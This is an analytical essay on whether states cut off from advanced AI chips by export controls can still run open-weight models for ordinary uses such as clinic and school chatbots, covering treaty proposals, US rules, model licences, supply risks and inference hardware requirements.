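# Open-weight AI models as a source of ordinary AI benefits for states denied advanced computing power

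## Withholding training compute while sparing ordinary use

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. American, Chinese and European developers have all released such models. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and many other countries, and some scholars want the supplier states to act together to prevent certain actors from developing AI on a large scale. Defenders of these restrictions often say that everyday uses of AI would continue much as before. In a restricted country, whether they did would depend heavily on open-weight models.

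Suppose a ministry in such a country wants a chatbot in the national language for its clinics and schools, so that nurses can ask about drug interactions and pupils can ask about fractions. American suppliers are barred from selling it the best chips, but it has a modest budget, a few programmers and a room of ordinary servers. Can it download a model and run it?

### Training, inference and who holds the weights

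Training produces the weights. A developer feeds the model trillions of words and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next word better. All the chips in the cluster work on the same set of weights and have to exchange their adjustments constantly. A leading developer therefore needs many thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100) with very fast links between them.

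Inference means running a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The model writes its answer to a question one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Different users' questions are independent, so a country can process them on separate machines in separate towns. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training needs so much more bandwidth between chips than inference does that low-bandwidth cables would effectively confine a cluster to inference.

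Training also takes far more arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), than answering a question. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes about 4×10¹³ FLOP. The training run therefore used as much computation as roughly 80 billion answers, enough for ten million people to ask one question a day for about 22 years. This comparison understates the computation needed for ordinary use because it ignores long prompts and the far longer text that "reasoning" models write before they reply. Still, the gap explains why some people think a supplier could withhold compute for training while allowing ordinary use.

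The ministry's position also depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, which it or its government can cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A model on the ministry's own disk would have kept working. The paper concludes that small states can realistically control inference, deployment and data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

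Export controls on AI raise concerns about ordinary uses that controls on missile parts seldom do. This is because AI looks like a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for one that finds uses in nearly every trade and keeps improving as people build on it. Electricity is the standard example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) acknowledges that comparison but prefers one with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, because AI too could cause mass destruction. The choice of comparison matters because refusing a country electricity would hurt every clinic in it, while refusing it enriched uranium is routine. The claim under test is that suppliers can withhold only frontier training compute, the large clusters that produce the most capable models, treating it like uranium while leaving the rest of AI to spread like electricity.

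### What the proposals withhold and what they exempt

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI far smarter than people would lead to human extinction. They have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing towards that level "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Its parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The parties would also place every cluster larger than 16 H100s in declared, inspected facilities, where existing AI services could keep running.

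The figure of 16 is based on how long training would take. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so training at the prohibited scale would be impractical for a cheat with that much hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each. A ministry in a member state could therefore run a large open model, and train it a little further on its own medical guidelines, without on-site inspection.

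A ministry in a state that stayed out would not have this assurance. Under the draft, parties would by default deny any sale of AI chips to a non-party, whatever the quantity or purpose. Even ordinary processors would need authorisation if made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a standard more than a decade old. Scher and colleagues intend the right to hold chips as an incentive to join. They would let non-parties go on renting monitored chips inside member states, but they add that the parties could stop that too, along with access to models through online services. They write that preventing people from using open-weight models already released is not feasible, so they would restrict only large-scale further training, above 10²³ FLOP. Non-parties would therefore keep much of their ordinary use.

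They add that if someone has already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well. On their account, denying compute only for training is therefore possible only if the halt comes before such a system has been trained.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI) base their proposals on rivalry between great powers rather than on a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, and they want states to distinguish those projects from data centres that only run consumer services, which inspections could help to spare. This exemption for ordinary use would protect facilities from attack but give nobody a right to buy chips. Their nonproliferation measures target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist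 groups and small pariah states. They argue that governments should treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by licensing each sale, checking where the chips end up and requiring firmware that disables a chip outside its permitted country.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce an "operational mode" that permits inference but blocks training unless the authorities approve. This comes close to the claim under test, since a supplier could in principle sell such chips to a state it does not trust. They do not propose such sales, and present the feature as one more safeguard against unauthorised computing power. They would restrict open weights by capability, with an international ban on releasing models as capable as an expert virologist. A clinic chatbot would presumably fall below that threshold. They also argue that as AI takes over more work, a nation's economic power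 will depend on how capable its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Because running them is inference, this is a reason to doubt that training compute is the only kind worth withholding.

The US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 came closer than any other government measure to writing this distinction into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced it in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). In the announcement, national security advisor Jake Sullivan said the framework was meant to keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI to spread. Small orders of chips could go to most of the world without a licence, and the framework did not control open-weight models. Winter-Levy (2025),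 in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, judged that it would mainly affect the few countries able to build major AI data centres and that others could still get most of AI's benefits. But the exception for small orders did not cover countries under a US arms embargo.

In all three schemes, the explicit provisions for ordinary use chiefly benefit members, partners or rivals too strong to exclude. None sets aside chips for clinics and schools in the least trusted states. If those states are also to have ordinary uses of AI while being denied training compute, they will need another source, and models that anyone can download are the obvious candidate.

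### Four kinds of exclusion

How much an excluded state depends on that source varies with the kind of exclusion, and four kinds need separate treatment.

**States under broad sanctions or an arms embargo**, such as Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, face the most complete restrictions. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten counts 24 countries on the American list of arms-embargoed destinations, Country Group D:5, including Cambodia, Haiti, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. None of these four is a plausible contender at the AI frontier, yet American officials presumptively deny them advanced chips, as they do Russia. Unlike them, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba are under wide trade sanctions, which can make even ordinary computers and foreign services hard to buy.

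Renting chips abroad used to be a way around the export controls. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. In November 2026 it issued a rule that narrows this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide a company from a D:5 country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. A service of the ministry's size would fall below the threshold, so the chip rules still allow it, though the sanctions might not.

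**China** is on the same D:5 list as Haiti, but its situation is very different. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review sales to China of chips below a certain performance level case by case instead of presuming to refuse them, while the most powerful chips remain off limits. China also makes its own AI chips and is a leading publisher of open-weight models, so it is both an excluded state and a supplier to the others.

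**Middle states** are those the Diffusion Framework would have capped. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips, arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out, and nearly everyone else, including India and Poland, fell in between. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), each middle state could import 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by an agreement with Washington. Officials would refuse imports beyond the cap. Any single buyer could also take 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national allowance. That is more than a hundred times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and far more than a clinic chatbot needs. For these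 states, the framework came close to denying only frontier training.

The framework never took practical effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it was dropping it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the burden on industry and the resentment of partners relegated to "second-tier" status among the reasons. The Bureau did not enforce the framework after that, but formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, through the new rule on remote access, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Many accounts nevertheless date the rescission from the May 2025 announcement. The tiers and caps are gone, but many countries still need licences for advanced chips. About 40 already needed them, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,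 Thailand and Brazil, with exemptions for recipients from the United States. The middle states remain a useful category, because a government that wants to ration large clusters without stopping small purchases would probably adopt something like the caps again.

**States outside a future supplier club** are a hypothetical category, since no such club exists yet. It would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate what nuclear goods they will export and to whom. Countries that did not join the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would be in this position. A country that the United States refuses today can still ask China, although Winter-Levy reported in January 2025 that American officials saw no evidence that China could export AI chips in large numbers. If both countries belonged to the club, outsiders would largely lose that option. The club's members might also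 stop publishing new open-weight models, which would leave outsiders with the copies they already had.

In each of these cases, open-weight models support two conclusions that are in tension. They make the denial narrower, because a state that can run downloaded models on its own hardware keeps most of the ordinary benefits of AI even when it cannot train a frontier model. They also make the denial less effective, because a state that can download a model close to the frontier has lost little of what its suppliers meant to withhold.

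## Where open-weight models come from and who could stop the supply

Both conclusions assume that an excluded state can keep downloading good models. Companies in China, the United States and France make nearly all of the strong ones, and they have no obligation to publish their future models.

The table below lists some of the main releases. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs. The number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token, largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

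| Country | Model (developer) | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own |
| China | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, also called Zhipu) | June 2026 | – | – | MIT |
| China | DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT |
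| China | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| United States | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 31 billion | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| United States | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 29 October 2026 | about 1 trillion | 52 billion | Mistral's own |

Xiaomi (MiMo) in China and Nvidia (Nemotron) and Meta (Muse Glimmer) in the United States also publish weights. The largest models are Chinese, and Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Mistral claims the highest score of any Western open model on one widely used index, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Chinese models rank above it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded that the United States has no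 open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance.

The best available open model currently comes from China. A ministry that wants a chatbot for clinics may not need the largest model, so it could choose an American or French one.

### Why companies publish weights

A developer that publishes its weights loses some sales, because customers can run the model themselves or buy access from a rival. But it gains users quickly, and most of them cannot run a model as large as Moonshot's K3. The K3 weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with many accelerators, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Many users therefore pay Moonshot to run the model for them. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million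 tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3.

Other companies profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the most prominent defenders of open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Many supporters of open weights also want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

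The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open-weight models. The House committees report that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of exporting cheap technology to create lasting dependence. The committees say the leading Chinese developers lose a great deal of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees were arguing for American countermeasures, and ordinary competition for customers would explain much of the same behaviour. But if the committees are even partly right, the supply depends on subsidies that Beijing could withdraw.

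These motives have nothing to do with clinics in sanctioned countries. Such countries benefit because a developer that publishes a model for customers in California or Singapore has no practical way to keep it from others. These countries have no contract with the developer and little influence over what it does next.

Launching a model and publishing its weights are also separate decisions. Moonshot offered K3 through its own paid service on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. The interval was 12 days for K3.1 Pro and 23 days for Mistral Large 4. During that time, each company was already selling the model but could still have kept the weights private. A government that wanted to prevent publication would have had the same period to act.

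### Licences and sanctioned users

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone, whatever their nationality, use, alter and redistribute a model. Moonshot and Mistral add conditions based on the user's business, not its country. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes two conditions for K3. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million a year. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Mistral allows commercial use and further training, but anyone offering Large 4 to others as a service must buy a licence.

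The ministry's chatbot would meet neither of Moonshot's thresholds, but a large cloud company in the same country might meet the first. Mistral's condition applies to a service of any size. A company covered by either condition would need a contract with a foreign supplier, and sanctions may forbid the supplier to sign it. A licence that mentions no country can therefore still exclude businesses in sanctioned states, while letting government bodies run the model for themselves.

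Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to comply with trade-control laws, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence for some of its Hunyuan models. Terms like these give the developer grounds to sue, but they do not stop a downloaded model from working. A private hospital group with assets abroad might take the risk of a lawsuit seriously, but a government already under sanctions probably would not.

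### The law on published weights

American export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods, so sending a controlled file abroad counts as an export. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Diffusion Framework, which capped chip exports and created a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of closed AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and officials would have refused by default outside a short list of allies. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained in a facility built around American chips.

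The US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models from the controls in its AI diffusion rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The Bureau explained in the rule that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. It also allowed the threshold for control to rise with the largest open model, because there was little point in controlling a closed model weaker than one anybody could download.

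This reasoning depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. Open models have since come within months of the best closed models on many tests, so an official who accepted the Bureau's argument then could reject the exemption now without contradicting themselves.

Even without the exemption, the threshold might have missed today's open models. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3×10²⁴ operations, in line with the figure from Scher and colleagues. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used, to reach 10²⁶ by this formula. This is only a rough guide because later stages of training add to the total.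 Still, a developer can apparently approach the frontier while staying under a limit meant to cover frontier models.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule that rescinded the framework in November 2026 also deleted 4E091. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights.

Published weights also have a broader protection that predates modern AI. The export regulations do not apply to technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website normally qualifies. The exemption applies whoever downloads the file, including someone in an arms-embargoed country. It most clearly covers a model under the MIT licence. Its coverage is arguable if a developer releases a model only to applicants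 it approves, or if the licence limits redistribution.

Sanctions are a separate body of law, which the US Treasury administers. They restrict dealings with a country or person regardless of the product, and they bind Americans even where the export regulations do not apply. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from most sanctions, mainly to protect trade in books, films and similar works. The exemption could reasonably be read to cover a finished, public file of weights, but the Treasury does not extend it to work that someone creates or alters for a particular customer. An American engineer who adapted a public model for an Iranian hospital would generally need a Treasury licence, even though the hospital could use the unadapted file without one.

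American developers of closed models generally do not offer their services in Iran, Russia or North Korea. American sites that host open weights are subject to sanctions law and have to decide how cautious to be. They include Hugging Face, where Moonshot and Mistral published their latest weights. GitHub, the American site that stores much of the world's open-source software, restricted the accounts of users in Iran in 2019 and restored full service in 2021, after the Treasury had granted it a licence. An American host can make downloading harder for people in a sanctioned country, and may do so out of caution even where the law does not require it, but it cannot remove copies of a public file held elsewhere.

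Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they are public. If so, a government that wants to limit the supply has to act before publication.

### A service withdrawn in June 2026

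Closed models are much easier to withdraw than open-weight ones. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, only days after releasing them. Khawam reports that the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a licence for foreigners living in the United States as well as for those abroad.

The National Law Review commentary stresses how little procedure the department followed. It issued no rule and published neither its first letter nor a second one, dated 26 June, that exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with additional safeguards. At the end of July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. OpenAI accepted a similar restriction on GPT-5.6, then its latest model, which it would sell only to customers that officials had cleared, according to Dawn's *US crackdown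 on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

The letter reportedly relied on the department's general export-control powers and its rules on military-intelligence users rather than on the dormant 4E091. Deleting 4E091 in November therefore did not remove the power to issue another such letter.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in the same month, and American government evaluators judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. An order of this kind could not cut off anyone who had a copy and a computer to run it on, but a ministry renting GLM-5.2 from a foreign cloud company could lose access as quickly as it could to a closed model.

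The episode drew attention to open models, but it probably did not cause much of their growth. Dawn reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January 2026 to 33 per cent in June. Most of that period came before the letter, and open models were already attracting users who found closed ones expensive.

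Iran and Russia lost little in June because American companies were already not serving them. The directive mattered more to the middle states and to allies, whose businesses had assumed they would keep access. It gave them a reason to hold an open model in reserve even if a closed one worked better.

### What Washington could do

A month later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and American officials began to argue about open models as such. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Officials also accused it of distilling Fable 5, an American model, by training K3 on Fable 5's answers. Moonshot had not publicly responded when it released the weights, according to Digital Trends.

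Twenty-five companies published a letter on 24 July urging Washington not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. They argued that open weights support innovation and cybersecurity research and let organisations run AI on their own infrastructure. Within a day the number of signatories had reportedly doubled, with OpenAI, Google, AMD and Cisco among the new names. Amazon and Anthropic did not sign.

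Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The argument for reviewing open models before release is that nobody can recall a dangerous one afterward. Developers can build in safeguards, but the House committees say that users can remove them with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Amodei's proposal could burden open developers more than closed ones, because a closed developer that failed a review could fix its service and try again at any time, while an open developer has to get its model right before publishing it.

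Both camps have money at stake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI faced price pressure from Chinese open models and were privately lobbying for restrictions on them, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Most of the letter's backers had business interests in open models. These interests are a reason to check both camps' claims about risk and benefit against other evidence, but they do not show which camp is right.

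The administration did not impose a general ban. On 4 August officials told American AI companies that the government's new voluntary safety tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes other options under discussion, including putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings and making American companies that host the models liable for them. By mid-October distillation had not led the government to put any developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou found that Washington was instead moving towards technical defences against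 distillation, support for American open models and bans on government purchases.

The House committees took a similar position in their report of 20 November, which recommended building an American alternative, tracking which models American organisations run, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies. They compared Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid to remove. They expected models to be harder to deal with because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

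Nearly all of these measures concern the use of Chinese models in the United States, so they would not directly affect a clinic in Zimbabwe. Even the Entity List has limited reach, because it restricts what suppliers may send to a company but doesn't stop the company from publishing its models. Z.ai is on the list and still released GLM-5.2. Full financial sanctions would go further and could lead American hosts to drop a developer's models. They would also cut the developer off from American customers, whose payments help fund the next model. According to figures in The Indian Express, American businesses account for 30 to 46 per cent of enterprise use of Chinese open models on services such as OpenRouter.

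Washington has more influence over how good the next models are. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad. A foreign data centre that already supplies them with significant computing power has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue, according to WilmerHale. If Chinese developers end up with less computing power to train frontier models, every country that relies on their open models will get weaker ones, perhaps a year or two later, and other excluded states will have fewer of the ordinary benefits of AI.

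Defences against distillation could have a similar effect. The House committees claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering their conversation history, to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. Measures like these will slow the development of later open models if the committees are right about how much distillation contributes, but will have little effect if Chinese developers mostly rely on their own research. The next few releases should give some indication of which is the case.

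### What Beijing and the developers could do

China's government could stop the largest source of open models more directly, because their developers are subject to its laws. The House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are too risky to release, China will not want them open either. Anyone could use an open model that can find and exploit software flaws, including China's adversaries and criminals within China.

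The strategy that the committees describe, however, gives China a reason to keep its models open. Countries that build their public services on Chinese models will tend to buy Chinese support, cloud services and eventually chips, and China would lose some of that influence by closing the models. China has also used diplomacy to promote itself as a supplier. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing would find it embarrassing to cut off members of an organisation founded on that complaint.

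Embarrassment is a weak guarantee, though. Li's proposal did not commit Chinese companies to publishing weights. Beijing could keep its promise to share AI by offering members a hosted service instead of downloadable files, which would give it the same power to cut off access that Washington used in June. A statement about sharing AI with developing countries could mean either arrangement, and the difference is large for an excluded state.

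Developers may also close their models for commercial reasons. Meta was once the leading advocate of open weights, but Dawn reported in the summer of 2026 that it had stepped back from that position. The retreat was not complete, since Meta has since published Muse Glimmer. Moonshot's licence already requires large hosting companies to negotiate, and the House committees see such terms as the start of an effort by Chinese developers to make money from the users they have won. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* mentions a report that Moonshot was seeking $2 billion from investors at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible stock-market listing. Investors at that valuation may well question the company's practice of giving away its main product.

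So far Moonshot has responded by continuing to publish. It released the K3.1 Pro weights in November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms, and said it would keep advancing open intelligence. But it removed cybersecurity data from the training material to limit misuse. According to Moonshot figures reported by Metro Libre, the published version solves 81 per cent of the problems on one hard security test, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. The gap is modest, and the removal does not seem to have hurt the model's coding or office work. A developer that can weaken a model only in dangerous areas has less reason to withhold its weights, so this approach could prolong the supply of models for ordinary use if governments accept it.

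If China and the United States both closed their best models, few alternatives would be left. The National Law Review commentary reports that the two countries control roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that Mistral is the only developer elsewhere that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. Many "sovereign" models depend on a foreign developer's base model. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION also moved to a Qwen base. These projects could keep using their current base models, but their next versions depend on Alibaba's next release. Mistral already sells commercial licences, and EU law could add to its costs because the exemptions for freely licensed models do not cover those classed as a systemic risk.

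Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a "more capable and more politically exposed" hedge than people commonly assume. The exposure concerns the supply of future models. One government alone could probably not end that supply as long as developers in other countries kept publishing, but a supplier club that included both the United States and China could come close.

### What would survive a cut-off

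If such a club formed and its members stopped publishing, the ministry would still have its file, and the chatbot would work as well as before. The copies in circulation are too numerous to collect. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed a billion downloads, according to the National Law Review commentary, and many of those copies are now part of other products under other names.

The ministry can also keep the service up to date in some respects without the developer's consent. A chatbot can look up a new treatment guideline in a database and use it in its answer, with no change to the weights. Programmers can train the model further on local medical records or on a language it handles badly, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. They can also repair the software around the model.

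The ministry would not receive the model's successors. By then users in member states would have models that make fewer mistakes, handle longer tasks and cost less to run, while the ministry would still have its old one. It could not match those gains by fine-tuning, because most of them come from the large training runs that its suppliers are denying it. The original developer also would not help if someone found a flaw in the model, such as a way to make it reveal patients' data. The gap would widen each year, quickly if frontier developers kept up their present pace and slowly if the club had also agreed to halt, as Scher and colleagues propose.

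How much a state kept would therefore depend on what it had downloaded before the cut-off. The K3 weights would fit on one ordinary hard disk, so a government could store copies of every model in the table for the price of a few office computers, though running them for a whole country would cost much more.

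## The hardware needed to serve a model to a country

A ministry can store Kimi K3 on one hard disk but cannot serve it from there. The computer has to read all of the model's active weights to write each token, which would take several minutes from an ordinary hard disk. The weights therefore have to be held in accelerator memory, which is thousands of times faster and far more expensive. The number of accelerators a country needs depends on the model, how many people use it at once and how much text it writes for each user.

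### How a server answers a question

When the service starts, the server copies the weights from disk into the accelerators' memory, where they stay for every later request. One user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 Nvidia H200s, successors to the H100 with more memory, reported on Hugging Face that loading took about 11 minutes.

Suppose a nurse asks about a drug interaction. The server first processes the whole prompt, which contains her question, the ministry's standing instructions and any guideline text the software has looked up. Engineers call this stage prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process its words in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

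The server then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. This stage is called decode. For each token, the chips read the active weights from memory and do little arithmetic with them, so decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data.

The server also needs memory for each conversation. It stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, but slowly in Kimi K3, because only 24 of its 93 layers store anything for each token. Figures from the chipmaker AMD (2026) imply that K3's cache takes about 14 kilobytes per token. A clinic conversation of 2,000 tokens would need 28 megabytes, and one of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, about 14.5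 gigabytes.

Serving one person at a time would waste most of the hardware's capacity. With batching, the chips use each set of weights they fetch to compute the next token for many people. The research firm Signal65 tested gpt-oss-120b on a single H200 and reported in *AI On-Premises* (2025) that one user alone received 190 tokens a second. With 128 users at once, the chip produced 2,668 tokens a second in total, 14 times as many. Each user received 21 tokens a second, or about 16 words, which is still faster than people normally read.

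### Memory and speed for three models

Two formulas give a first estimate of what a model needs:

memory for the weights in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Developers train most models with 16 bits per parameter, but quantization can cut this to 8 or 4 with a small loss of accuracy. The table applies the formulas to three models at 4 bits. The gaming card is a typical high-end one with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the accelerator is the 80-gigabyte H100.

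| Model | Weights | Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Active weights | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.5 GB | 1 gaming card | 1 TB/s | 15.5 GB | 65 tokens/s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.5 GB | 1 H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 2.5 GB | 1,340 tokens/s |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s | 60 TB/s | 52 GB | 1,160 tokens/s |

A single clinic could run Gemma on a desktop computer. gpt-oss-120b has nearly four times as many parameters and needs a more expensive chip, but it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, so its maximum throughput is much higher. It also fits in a high-end Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025).

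Real machines fall well short of these ceilings. The formula gives about 1,900 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b on an H200, ten times what Signal65 measured for a single user. One reason is that developers usually keep some weights at 16 bits, so the chips must fetch more bytes than the table assumes. Another, described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), is that a chip works in thousands of small steps, and the delays in starting and finishing each one add up. Memory bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each generation of chips, but these delays have hardly changed. They matter less in a large batch because many users share them.

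The simple arithmetic also underestimates the memory Kimi K3 needs. Moonshot published the part of the model that holds most of its parameters at 4 bits and much of the rest at 16, so the files take up 1.56 terabytes instead of 1.4, which raises the minimum from 18 H100s to 20. The model's internal dimensions also have to divide evenly among the chips. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), from the cloud company Hyperstack, explains that 16 H100s are too few to hold K3 and 24 would leave a remainder, so the company had to use 32. It charged $64 an hour for them. AMD fitted the model on eight of its newer MI355X chips, each of which has more than three times the memory of an H100.

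K3 is also slow on older chips. By AMD's breakdown of the files, the weights K3 uses for each token total roughly 130 gigabytes, because many of them are stored at 16 bits. Sixteen H200s could in theory read that much data from memory about 590 times a second. The user on Hugging Face got 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. H200s cannot calculate directly in K3's 4-bit format and have to convert the weights as they go. The test was also an early attempt, made within days of the release, and the total was still rising when it stopped. At 147 tokens a second, the machines could write about 25,000 answers of 500 tokens a day, which might be enough for a ministry's staff but not for a country.

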